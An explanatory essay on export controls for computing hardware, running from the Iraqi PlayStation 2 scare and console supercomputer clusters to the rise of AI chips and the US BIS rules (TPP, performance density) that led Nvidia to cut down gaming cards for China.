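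Nearly all the experts who commented were sceptical. In *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations* (Huffman, 2000), Eric Newhouse of a games website said that the PlayStation 2, as shipped, could not link its processors with those of other consoles, and that an ordinary powerful computer would calculate trajectories better. Farah had anticipated part of this objection by pointing to a hard drive and network connection that Sony planned to sell, and researchers did later build clusters of PlayStations. John Carey, a defence consultant, thought faster computing would do little for Iraq's missiles, which were old Soviet designs and too inaccurate to threaten ships. A source close to British intelligence told reporters that Iraq had plenty of PCs anyway.

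The story was also wrong about the supposed legal loophole, at least under American law. Robert Majak, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, told Krebs that the limit for Iraq was 6 MTOPS and that the PlayStation 2 almost certainly exceeded it. Majak said Iraq would have done better to look for desktop PCs, some of which reached 6,500 MTOPS. *The PlayStations of Saddam Hussein* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 2001) said that no law had been broken because the console was too cheap for the export ban, but this seems to confuse Japan's value limit with the American rules.

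No public evidence emerged that Iraq had used the consoles for military computing. Legends Revealed rates the story false, which is fair for the supercomputer claim but a little too strong for the claim about the purchases, since somebody seems to have bought 1,400 old PlayStations in Detroit. If so, the purchase came to light because it was so large. An informant noticed a group buying up toy shops' stock, whereas a person buying one console would not have stood out among millions of customers.

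### The EU ban on controllers

In 2025 the European Union restricted game hardware because Russian soldiers were using video game controllers to fly drones in Ukraine. Its initial plans went further. In January, Brussels Signal's *EU proposes bans on aluminium, video game consoles in new Russia sanctions* (2025) reported on a proposal to restrict console sales. In February, a diplomat described a list of consoles, joysticks and flight simulators, according to *EU to ban sales of video game consoles to Russia* from the Russian state news agency TASS.

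The package that the EU adopted on 24 February 2025 covered video game controllers but dropped the consoles. The European Commission's *EU adopts 16th sanctions package against Russia* (2025) lists "video-game controllers used by the Russian army to pilot drones on the battlefield". WN Hub, a games industry site, reports that the ban covers wired and wireless gamepads, joysticks and other input devices for consoles. Dropping the consoles made sense if the aim was to hinder drone pilots, because the controller is the part they use.

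The EU placed a matching ban on exports to Belarus the same day to stop goods from reaching Russia through it. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/392* (2025) describes the additions, including controllers for drones, as items that Russia has used in its war. Japan had listed the PlayStation 2 for what its components might do, whereas the EU was responding to a use that soldiers had already found and did not need a performance threshold to describe the product. The regulation makes exceptions for non-military buyers with humanitarian or medical purposes, but not for gaming. Britain announced its own ban on 24 April, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UK bans export of video game controllers to Russia*.

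There is little evidence of how well the ban has worked. Yasha Haddaji, the head of a Russian association of game distributors and importers, had predicted that an EU ban on consoles would make no difference, because the manufacturers are not based in Europe and supplies don't pass through it. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at the website Mobile-Review, made a similar prediction in TASS's *EU prohibits export of gaming controllers to Russia*. Both were talking about consoles, before the ban took effect, and neither is a neutral observer of European sanctions. But their point about supply is plausible, especially as Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony had already suspended sales to Russia and the goods were evidently still getting in. The European Commission says Russia's attempts to get round sanctions are clear evidence that they are having an impact. The attempts suggest that sanctions are making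 things harder for Russia, but they don't show how many controllers still reach drone units.

Each smuggled controller is useful by itself, so if an army gets only a tenth of the controllers it wants, a tenth of its pilots can still fly with them as well as before. A cluster with only a tenth of the consoles it needs takes at least ten times as long over every calculation, and the answer may come too late to be useful. A ban on controllers therefore has to stop nearly every small parcel to deny Russia the capability, whereas a limit on consoles could let travellers take one each and still obstruct anyone trying to buy 4,000.

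## Clusters built from ordinary parts and game consoles

In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working for NASA, connected 16 PCs with Intel 486 processors by Ethernet, the usual office network, and called the result Beowulf. The name came to cover any parallel computer built largely from mass-produced hardware and running the free operating system Linux (Markoff, New York Times, 2003). McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the idea to US military researchers in the 1960s, but by the 1990s a university department could afford to try it.

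In a typical cluster, one computer divides a job into pieces and sends them to the others, which are called nodes. Each node works on its piece in its own memory, and the nodes pass results to each other over the interconnect. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their price. The buyer therefore gets a very high peak speed for little more than the cost of the PCs, but may be unable to use much of it.

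### What a slow network costs

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, can reach 153 billion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, according to *Energy Efficiency Evaluation and Benchmarking of AFRL's Condor High Performance Computer* (Luley, Usmail and Barnell, 2011). Its network connection carries at most 125 million bytes a second, or about 31 million such numbers. A laboratory with 100 consoles, each running at 150 billion FLOP/s, would finish a job of 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations in 100 seconds if the consoles never had to wait.

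A set of 10,000 simulated missile flights, each with slightly different winds, comes close to this. No flight affects any other, so 100 consoles can each run 100 flights independently. Each console receives a few starting figures and returns a few results. The whole job takes about 100 seconds, and 200 consoles would halve the time.

A weather forecast with the same number of operations is much harder to split. Say it has 10,000 time steps and each console looks after one square of the map. Calculating a step takes a console 0.01 seconds. But the weather at the edge of a square depends on the square next door, so each console needs fresh values from its neighbours before it can start the next step. If it needs 500,000 values, or two million bytes, they take 0.016 seconds to arrive:

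10,000 × (0.01 + 0.016) = 260 seconds

The consoles now spend more than 60% of their time waiting. With 400 consoles instead of 100, each square has a quarter of the area but half the perimeter, so a step takes 0.0025 seconds of calculation and 0.008 seconds of waiting. The forecast then takes 105 seconds, so four times as many consoles make it only two and a half times as fast. Keeping the original 100 consoles and installing a network 40 times as fast would work slightly better, cutting the time to 104 seconds.

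Kerekes's *PS3 Cell Overview*, a set of slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the rule of thumb that a program on a PlayStation 3 cluster needs about 5,000 operations for every value it sends over the network. The forecast falls short of that with 3,000, while the missile flights far exceed it with billions. Small memories make the problem worse because they force programmers to cut a job into small pieces, which have more edge relative to their area. A PlayStation 3 has 256 megabytes of main memory, of which Linux can use only about 200.

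Careful programming can recover some of the lost speed. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) uses each number many times, so a console can work on one block while the next is still arriving. Barnell, who ran high-performance computing at an Air Force laboratory, argued that this method could keep PlayStation 3 clusters close to their peak speed even on large matrices. This is an exception to the pessimism about cheap networks, but the mathematics of some simulations does not allow it.

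### The GAO report of 2000

In December 2000, GAO concluded that US controls on fast computers were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. The licence limit for Tier 3 countries, such as China, India and Russia, was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The Commerce Department's own technical advisory committee had reported that figure in May 1999. Livermore confirmed it in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

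Countries of concern were already building clusters. GAO printed a photograph of one at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility was advertising its own design despite being on the Commerce Department's list of organisations suspected of links to weapons programmes. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a House committee led by Christopher Cox had also found that Chinese buyers were linking lower-end American machines. The committee wanted exporters' computers tested for their potential in clusters.

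The 70,000 figure needs some caution, however, because multiplying one computer's rating by the number in a cluster ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results, as GAO itself warned. Livermore's analysts thought that clusters of ordinary parts performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. If they meant a third of the useful work for the same rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster was roughly as good as a single machine rated at 23,000, which anyone in a Tier 3 country could buy without a licence.

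Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were also harder to run than to build. Operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between nodes, disks and archives, often by hand, because no vendor supplied the software. American laboratories paid manufacturers for this support. Livermore officials thought the labour would be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled staff were plentiful and cheap. Still, some problems cannot be divided into parallel parts, and a battlefield system may need answers faster than a cluster can provide them. GAO noted that limits on single machines could still work for military programs with such needs.

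GAO collected 12 ideas for repairing the system but endorsed none. Officials could control the interconnect, but network equipment was already cheap and made in factories around the world. They could rate a computer by the fastest configuration a customer might later create, which would catch buyers who added processors but not those who connected several computers after delivery. They could attach monitoring devices, but these would need the customer's cooperation and could not show what a program was for. A Defense Department official suggested concentrating on machines with very fast links between processor and memory, which a cluster could not easily imitate. Industry experts thought the whole market for such machines was about 300 a year.

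GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts on the weaknesses of the controls, and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the United States needed if rivals gained military strength from computers, including ones that required no licence. The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense accepted most of the findings but rejected both recommendations, saying they were already studying the issues. When GAO asked for documents showing this, neither department provided any.

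An industry and government panel met in 2004 to find a replacement for MTOPS, and it produced the adjusted peak performance formula that BIS adopted two years later. GAO recorded its recommendation as implemented, which seems generous, because it had written in its own report that a better measure for single computers would not solve the clustering problem. Neither the Defense Department nor Congress took action on countermeasures.

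Clustering had a quicker effect on the limits themselves. In January 2001 President Clinton raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS, based on what officials expected clusters to achieve by the end of that year. In *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Westin (2001) testified for GAO that the increase was premature because it let buyers order a finished machine nearly a year before they could assemble an equivalent. Defense officials had also concluded that Tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any performance level, but could not give GAO evidence of this. GAO had itself shown that clusters could exceed the old limit, but not that a cluster was as useful as a finished supercomputer, so its position conflicts less with that finding than it seems to. When President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, GAO objected that countries of concern would gain access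 to computers they had had difficulty getting.

### Seventy PlayStation 2s in Illinois

The scare about Iraqi PlayStations in 2000 was based on the assumption that the consoles could be turned into a supercomputer. In 2003 researchers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, tried to build one from 70 PlayStation 2s connected by Ethernet. Sony sold a Linux kit for the console that gave programmers direct access to the processor's two vector units, which normally calculated the shapes in games. NCSA's *Playing the supercomputer game* (2003) describes the project as a test of whether cheap graphics hardware could do scientific work. By then the team had the machines running together but still had to improve their performance and optimise scientific programs for them.

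The parts for the PlayStation cluster cost a little over $50,000 at retail prices, according to Linux Today's *From PlayStation to Supercomputer*, which quotes the New York Times. The researchers thought the cluster might perform half a trillion operations a second, but that it might not rank among the world's 500 fastest computers. NCSA also had a conventional cluster that year, with IBM hardware and a specialised network called Myrinet. TOP500, the ranking of the fastest machines, lists the IBM cluster in 31st place with a measured speed of nearly 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, whereas the PlayStation figure was an estimate of what the hardware might do.

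### Cheap consoles and Sony's change of mind

The PlayStation 3 was much more attractive. Its Cell processor, which Sony developed with Toshiba and IBM, was a slightly reduced version of a chip that IBM also put in servers. In *Limitations of the PlayStation 3 for High Performance Cluster Computing*, Buttari, Dongarra and Kurzak (2007) thought its $600 price made it an obvious candidate for a cheap cluster, despite its limitations.

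That price was low partly because Sony sold the early consoles for less than they cost to make, expecting to recover the money from games. A laboratory that bought hundreds of consoles and no games received this subsidy without giving Sony the later income. The loss on each console shrank as manufacturing became cheaper, but researchers also benefited from research and development that the games market had already paid for, as Littell (2010) pointed out in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*.

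Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux from the start, but it left the option out of the slimmer model it released in 2009. On 1 April 2010 it issued a software update that removed the option from older consoles too. Sony cited security concerns; a few months earlier, a hacker had announced that he had broken into the system. Owners who refused the update lost access to online gaming.

Existing clusters could keep running because they had no need for online gaming. Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, had 16 consoles that ran almost continuously for four years, according to Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities*. But expanding a cluster or replacing broken consoles became harder, because new consoles could not run Linux. GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* reports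 that the US Air Force worked directly with Sony to get older models for its own cluster. A smaller laboratory, or a buyer who wanted to stay unnoticed, would have had to search the second-hand market.

### The Condor Cluster

The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, opened the Condor Cluster in December 2010. Its 78 working servers each controlled 22 PlayStation 3s, for a total of 1,716, though Littell's announcement before the opening listed 1,760. The servers also contained 156 Nvidia graphics processors made for computing. The Air Force first put the cost at about $2 million, and Luley and colleagues later put it at $2.5 million. Barnell said in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) that the cheapest comparable supercomputers would cost $50 million to $80 million.

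The laboratory had chosen tasks that suited the hardware. One was to turn radar signals from an aircraft into a detailed image of an area 30 kilometres across. Keeping up with the sensor required more than 200 trillion FLOP/s. The engineers rewrote the method to avoid nearly all 64-bit arithmetic. Another program read 20 pages of text a second and could restore sentences with 20 to 30% of the characters missing. Khanna used about 300 of the consoles to simulate colliding black holes and got 10 to 20 times his usual computing power.

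Condor's advertised speed of 500 trillion FLOP/s, of which the consoles supplied 270 trillion, was a theoretical peak for 32-bit numbers. Barnell estimated that this made it about the 35th fastest computer in the world, but TOP500 ranks computers by their measured speed in solving a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Most scientific applications need 64-bit precision, according to Berkeley Lab, and the console's chip was poor at 64-bit arithmetic. Luley and colleagues ran the 64-bit test on individual nodes and scaled up the results, which gave 41.7 trillion FLOP/s for the whole machine. By their figures, the consoles contributed only about 9 trillion of this while drawing nearly four-fifths of the power. The total was still optimistic because it left out the time the nodes would lose communicating with each other.

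China's Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer at the time, achieved about 2,570 trillion FLOP/s on the same test, some 60 times as much. Barnell told Graham that Condor was not meant to compete with the largest machines. It handled a demanding military task at a small fraction of the usual price. A government could not have relied on a speed limit for single machines to keep such radar processing from a rival, unless the limit was low enough to cover a games console. But for 64-bit simulations whose parts constantly exchange data, the same 1,716 consoles would have been a poor substitute for the supercomputer that the rival could not buy.

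The Cell design reached the top of the TOP500 ranking in 2008, in IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos rather than in a console. Roadrunner was the first computer to exceed 1,000 trillion FLOP/s on the ranking's test. It used a version of the chip that IBM had improved for 64-bit arithmetic and connected its nodes with a fast specialised network instead of ordinary Ethernet.

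## How AI chips grew out of the gaming market, and how far they have left it

The Condor Cluster contained Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) as well as PlayStations, and AI researchers adopted this kind of chip. Nvidia started in 1993 as a designer of GPUs, which draw the images in computer games. In 2012, advanced AI depended on the games market. If it still did, a government could hardly restrict AI hardware without restricting home computers too. The largest AI systems now need several components that gaming cards lack, but some of the factories that make those components also make parts for consumer phones and PCs.

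### Why a games chip suited neural networks

A full-HD screen has about two million pixels, and a game may need a new colour for each of them 60 times a second. The graphics chip, or GPU, must also work out where every object appears from the player's viewpoint, by multiplying the coordinates of each corner by a small matrix. The result for one corner or pixel rarely depends on its neighbour's, so a GPU splits the work among thousands of simple cores, whereas an ordinary processor has a few fast ones.

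A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, does much the same arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by a matrix of weights, the values that training adjusts. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs needs 16 million multiplications, none of which has to wait for another. This is why GPUs handle AI more efficiently than ordinary processors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

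Early GPUs were hard to use for anything except graphics. They had separate circuits for the corners of shapes and for pixels, and scientists had to encode their data as images. In 2006 Nvidia switched to uniform cores that could do a wider range of calculations. It then released CUDA, software that let programmers write general programs for these cores in a version of the C language. CUDA ran on gaming cards, so a student could learn it on a PC bought for games.

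Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 contest in recognising photographs, on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. Training took five to six days. The network was too large for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so they put half on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

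A GTX 580 could perform at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. Even if the two cards ran at that rate throughout, six days of training took no more than 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. At the same rate, the pair would need about a million years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the training-compute threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

### Memory, packaging and links

Nvidia has since added circuits for AI, but these alone do not distinguish its AI chips from its gaming cards. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores. The first ones each multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Nvidia added tensor cores to its gaming cards a year later to sharpen images.

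Memory is a bigger difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the chip, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Bandwidth matters because a standard language model reads all its weights from memory for each token (a word or part of one) that it writes. If the weights fill 70 billion bytes and the memory delivers one trillion bytes a second, a single user gets at most 14 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. With memory 3.5 times as fast, the limit would rise to 50 tokens a second.

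High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides the extra speed. On a gaming card, memory chips sit around the GPU on the circuit board, and each has 32 data lines. HBM makers stack the chips, connect them vertically and give each stack at least 1,024 lines. Nvidia has used HBM in data-centre GPUs since 2016 but still fits its desktop cards with the cheaper conventional memory. HBM also started in gaming, though. Nvidia's rival AMD sold it in the Radeon R9 Fury X card in 2015, then dropped it from gaming cards a few years later.

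The many data lines between a GPU and its memory need finer wiring than a circuit board can provide. TSMC therefore mounts the GPU and its memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon, a process called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, introduced in 2024, also join two large pieces of silicon in one package, because a single piece had grown almost as large as the manufacturing equipment could print. TSMC's chairman said in 2023 that a shortage of packaging capacity, not of chips, was limiting the supply of AI processors.

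Fast links between chips reduce the waiting that slowed the PlayStation clusters, where processors needed each other's results. A Blackwell data-centre GPU can exchange 1.8 trillion bytes a second with others through Nvidia's NVLink connections, about 14 times as much as through a standard PC slot. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020 could use NVLink to connect to one other card, but its successors cannot. The Blackwell version of Nvidia's NVL72 system links 72 GPUs in a single rack that weighs more than a tonne, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

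Customers are now buying whole systems of this kind. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports sales of the newest racks in the quarter to October 2026. According to ServeTheHome, data-centre networking revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was 263% higher than a year earlier, while revenue from computing chips was 58% higher. By the tests that Goodman and colleagues applied in 1995, such as size, price and sales channel, a rack is about as controllable as an old supercomputer, while a gaming card fails nearly all of them.

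### Nvidia's changing customers

Nvidia's revenue shows how quickly the balance shifted from gaming to AI. Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Revenues* compiles the figures up to January 2024 from the company's annual reports. Later figures come from the results Nvidia published in February (Nvidia, 2026) and in November. The 2025 gaming figure is calculated from the growth rate.

| Year or quarter ending | Gaming ($bn) | Data centre ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Gaming share |
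|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 53% |
| January 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 51% |
| January 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 47% |
| January 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 46% |
| January 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 34% |
| January 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 17% |
| January 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 9% |
| January 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 7% |
| October 2026 (quarter) | Under 8.2 | 107.6 | 115.8 | Under 7% |

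Nvidia's gaming revenue has grown, but its data-centre revenue grew 66-fold in the seven years to January 2026. Gamers paid for much of the early work on GPUs, but their purchases could no longer fund Nvidia's research and development, which cost $18.5 billion in the last of those years, more than the company's entire gaming revenue.

The October figure is only an upper limit because Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately in 2026. It now combines gaming with workstations, cars and other products as "Edge Computing", which Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) found to equal the sum of the old categories. Gaming made up 64% of that sum in the quarter to January 2026. At the same share, gaming would have brought in about $5.2 billion in the October quarter, or 4.5% of Nvidia's revenue.

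### Shared designs, software and factories

Nvidia still builds gaming and data-centre chips of the same generation from similar cores. Its L40S server card uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 gaming card. CUDA runs on both, so a programmer can write AI software at home and often move it to a data centre with few changes. Nvidia's support for AI on consumer hardware is growing. In August, Nvidia (2026) listed among its highlights a chip for Windows PCs with the full CUDA software, and a project to make leading open AI models run better on its consumer hardware.

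Some AI chips did not develop from gaming hardware. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for neural networks from the start. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with as much compute as two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings. A government that controlled only GPUs would miss TPUs. But TPUs and Nvidia's chips both need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC's factories, so a government with influence over the memory makers and TSMC could control the supply of both.

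TSMC's factories also depended on consumers for years, mainly phone buyers. A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion, so its owner needs customers who will order huge numbers early. Phone processors are ideal because they are small. Suppose a new process leaves one defect for every five square centimetres of silicon. By a standard formula, the share of chips without a defect is

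working share = e<sup>−(defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)</sup>

About 82% of phone processors with an area of one square centimetre would work, but only 20% of AI processors with an area of eight. Manufacturers can rescue some of the rest by switching off the damaged parts, but they still prefer to start a new manufacturing process with phone chips. Apple put TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in iPhones in 2018, and Nvidia used that process for a data-centre GPU in 2020. (The nanometre figures name generations of technology and are not measurements.) The 5-nanometre generation reached iPhones in 2020 and Nvidia's H100 in 2022.

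Smartphones provided almost half of TSMC's revenue in 2020. By 2024 their share had fallen to about 35%, while the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI, had risen to about 51%. Phone buyers still help pay for new manufacturing processes, but phones are no longer TSMC's largest source of revenue.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone

The United States had tried to keep this technology from the Chinese company Huawei by extending its export rules in 2020 to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying the company. In August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without revealing who had made its processor.

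The analysis firm TechInsights took one of the phones apart and found a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Export controls had denied SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it had used an older type and exposed the silicon several times for some layers. This method is slower and creates more opportunities for defects. TechInsights had already found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, but the phone's chip was much more complex and the phone was on general sale.

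The phone showed that SMIC could make such chips, but not how many or at what cost. Raimondo said soon afterwards that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Huawei's Ascend AI processors are several times as large as its phone chip, so by the formula above, a process adequate for phones may produce mostly unusable AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. That comparison covers only one site, but it is consistent with China having the technology and not producing enough chips.

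Phone sales also gave SMIC income and manufacturing experience. A rule aimed only at AI chips would have affected neither, which is an argument for controlling manufacturing equipment as well as finished processors.

### The memory squeeze of 2026

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they also supply memory for phones, PCs and gaming cards. Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same capacity. At that ratio, a factory that moves 30% of its production to HBM makes 30% less ordinary memory and gains only a third of that lost capacity in HBM. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to concentrate on larger customers such as AI data centres.

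Gamers soon paid more. Wccftech linked slower consumer demand for Nvidia's products in the quarter to April 2026 to high prices, and Spilled.gg's *Nvidia quietly drops gaming as a standalone segment in its investor reports* says that Nvidia blamed the cost of memory. AMD's gaming revenue fell 31% to $779 million in the second quarter, as 黑白 (2026) reported in *游戏玩家无人在意！AMD游戏收入暴跌31% NV早不再单列* on the Chinese site 3DM. AI was only part of the reason, as AMD mainly blamed lower orders for chips for the current consoles, which are near the end of their lives. But its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that component costs had also raised card prices and reduced demand.

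Factory space for processors is also tight. Nvidia can sell everything TSMC and its other partners produce, according to heise online's *Nvidia*, and AI customers pay far more than gamers for the same area of silicon. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gaming cards now compete for memory and factory space with products that earn their makers more.

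### Consumer goods and narrow points of control

| Part of the chain | Do consumer products use it? | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA software | Yes | Nvidia, as a free download |
| Ordinary memory | Yes | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron and Chinese firms |
| Most advanced chip factories | Yes | Mostly TSMC |
| Most advanced lithography machines | Only indirectly, to make chips | ASML |
| High-bandwidth memory | Almost never | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
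| Packaging that joins GPUs to HBM | Almost never | Mostly TSMC |
| Rack-scale systems | No | Nvidia and a few others |

HBM, its packaging and complete racks are the easiest to restrict without affecting households. BIS put HBM itself under export control in December 2024. Lithography machines are also a chokepoint, but withholding them from a country limits its phone industry as well as its AI industry.

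Chip factories are harder to regulate because a phone processor and an AI processor can come off the same production line. TSMC had unknowingly made parts for Huawei's AI chips while filling another company's order. In January 2025 BIS therefore told manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it, often by confirming it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027, but only for chips without HBM.

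That test works well for phones, since the processor in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro has 19 billion transistors. But the chip in Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card sold for games and built without HBM, has 76 billion, more than twice the higher limit.

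## Gaming cards under US chip rules

Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released its first export rule for AI chips. The card exceeded the rule's limit on processing speed, but Nvidia could still ship it to Shanghai without a licence because the rule covered only chips that also exceeded a second limit, and the card did not. A year later BIS dropped the second limit, and the card then needed a licence.

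### Speed and links in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List for advanced chips going to China. A chip needed a licence only if its total processing performance (TPP), or peak speed multiplied by bit length, was 4,800 or more and it could also exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

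Both limits closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Nvidia lists it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. The RTX 4090 is faster, at 330.3 trillion operations a second, which gives 5,285. But it exchanges data through an ordinary PC slot at 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the 600 GB/s limit.

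The link test separated data-centre chips from gaming cards without anyone having to ask what a customer wanted them for. It also had a technical basis, since slow links had held back the PlayStation clusters. But it gave Nvidia an easy way to keep selling to Chinese AI companies. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting their links to 400 GB/s but barely reducing their speed for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

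### TPP and performance density

The replacement rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It removed the link test, kept TPP and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

If a chip can work with several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. Only silicon with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

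The limit on performance density stops a manufacturer from dividing a fast chip into several small ones, each below the 4,800 threshold, for the customer to reconnect, because the small chips would have the same density as the large one. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04, just above the new limit of 5.92.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
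|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| Data-centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| Data-centre | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| Data-centre | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| Other | Under 4,800 | Any | None under this entry |

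The last two rows cover the exemption for consumer products. A note to the entry exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's second-fastest gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4080, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of 8.2. It does not need a licence, although a data-centre chip with the same figures would. The RTX 4090 is not exempt because its TPP is above 4,800.

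BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand it. The agency disagreed but said it had simplified the calculations. A shopkeeper can work out a card's TPP from a data sheet. Judging what a manufacturer designs or markets a chip for is harder, and has become more important as Chinese companies have started ordering workstation cards by the million.

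### A notice that shops cannot use

A card above the ceiling can still go to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. The notice gives the chip's TPP and performance density and includes documents showing how the manufacturer designs and markets the chip. BIS then either confirms the exception or tells the exporter to apply for a licence. Exporters cannot use this route for data-centre chips in the first two rows of the table.

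The exception does not work for gaming cards sold through distributors, though it otherwise seems to suit them well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *License exceptions*, each notice may name only one end user, and a distributor may not be a party to it. Nvidia could notify BIS about an animation studio in Shanghai that wanted 500 cards, but not about a wholesaler supplying computer shops. Apple's dealers had the same difficulty with the notices for the Power Mac G4 in 1999.

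The rules are looser for some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) added the second exception, ACA, which covers destinations such as Saudi Arabia and requires no notice. It does not cover companies headquartered in China, and the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the licence requirement still applies to their foreign offices. A dealer in Tokyo selling an RTX 5090 would therefore have to know who owns a corporate customer, and some shops elsewhere ask buyers to sign declarations.

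### Cards cut to fit

Nvidia responded to the ceiling by making slower cards for Chinese gamers. The RTX 4090D, announced in December 2023, has 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384, and the same clock speed. Its TPP falls in proportion:

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 = 4,707

That is 2% below the ceiling. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the card among products in which Nvidia disabled cores or links to comply with the controls.

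The next generation needed a larger performance cut. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but this figure assumes that half of the numbers are zeros and can be skipped. US rules don't count that speedup, so the card is rated at 1,676 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,704.

| Product | Introduced | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
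| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090D (China) | December 2023 | 4,707 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D (China) | January 2025 | 4,750 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D v2 (China) | August 2025 | 4,750 | 1,344 |
| H200 (data centre) | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |

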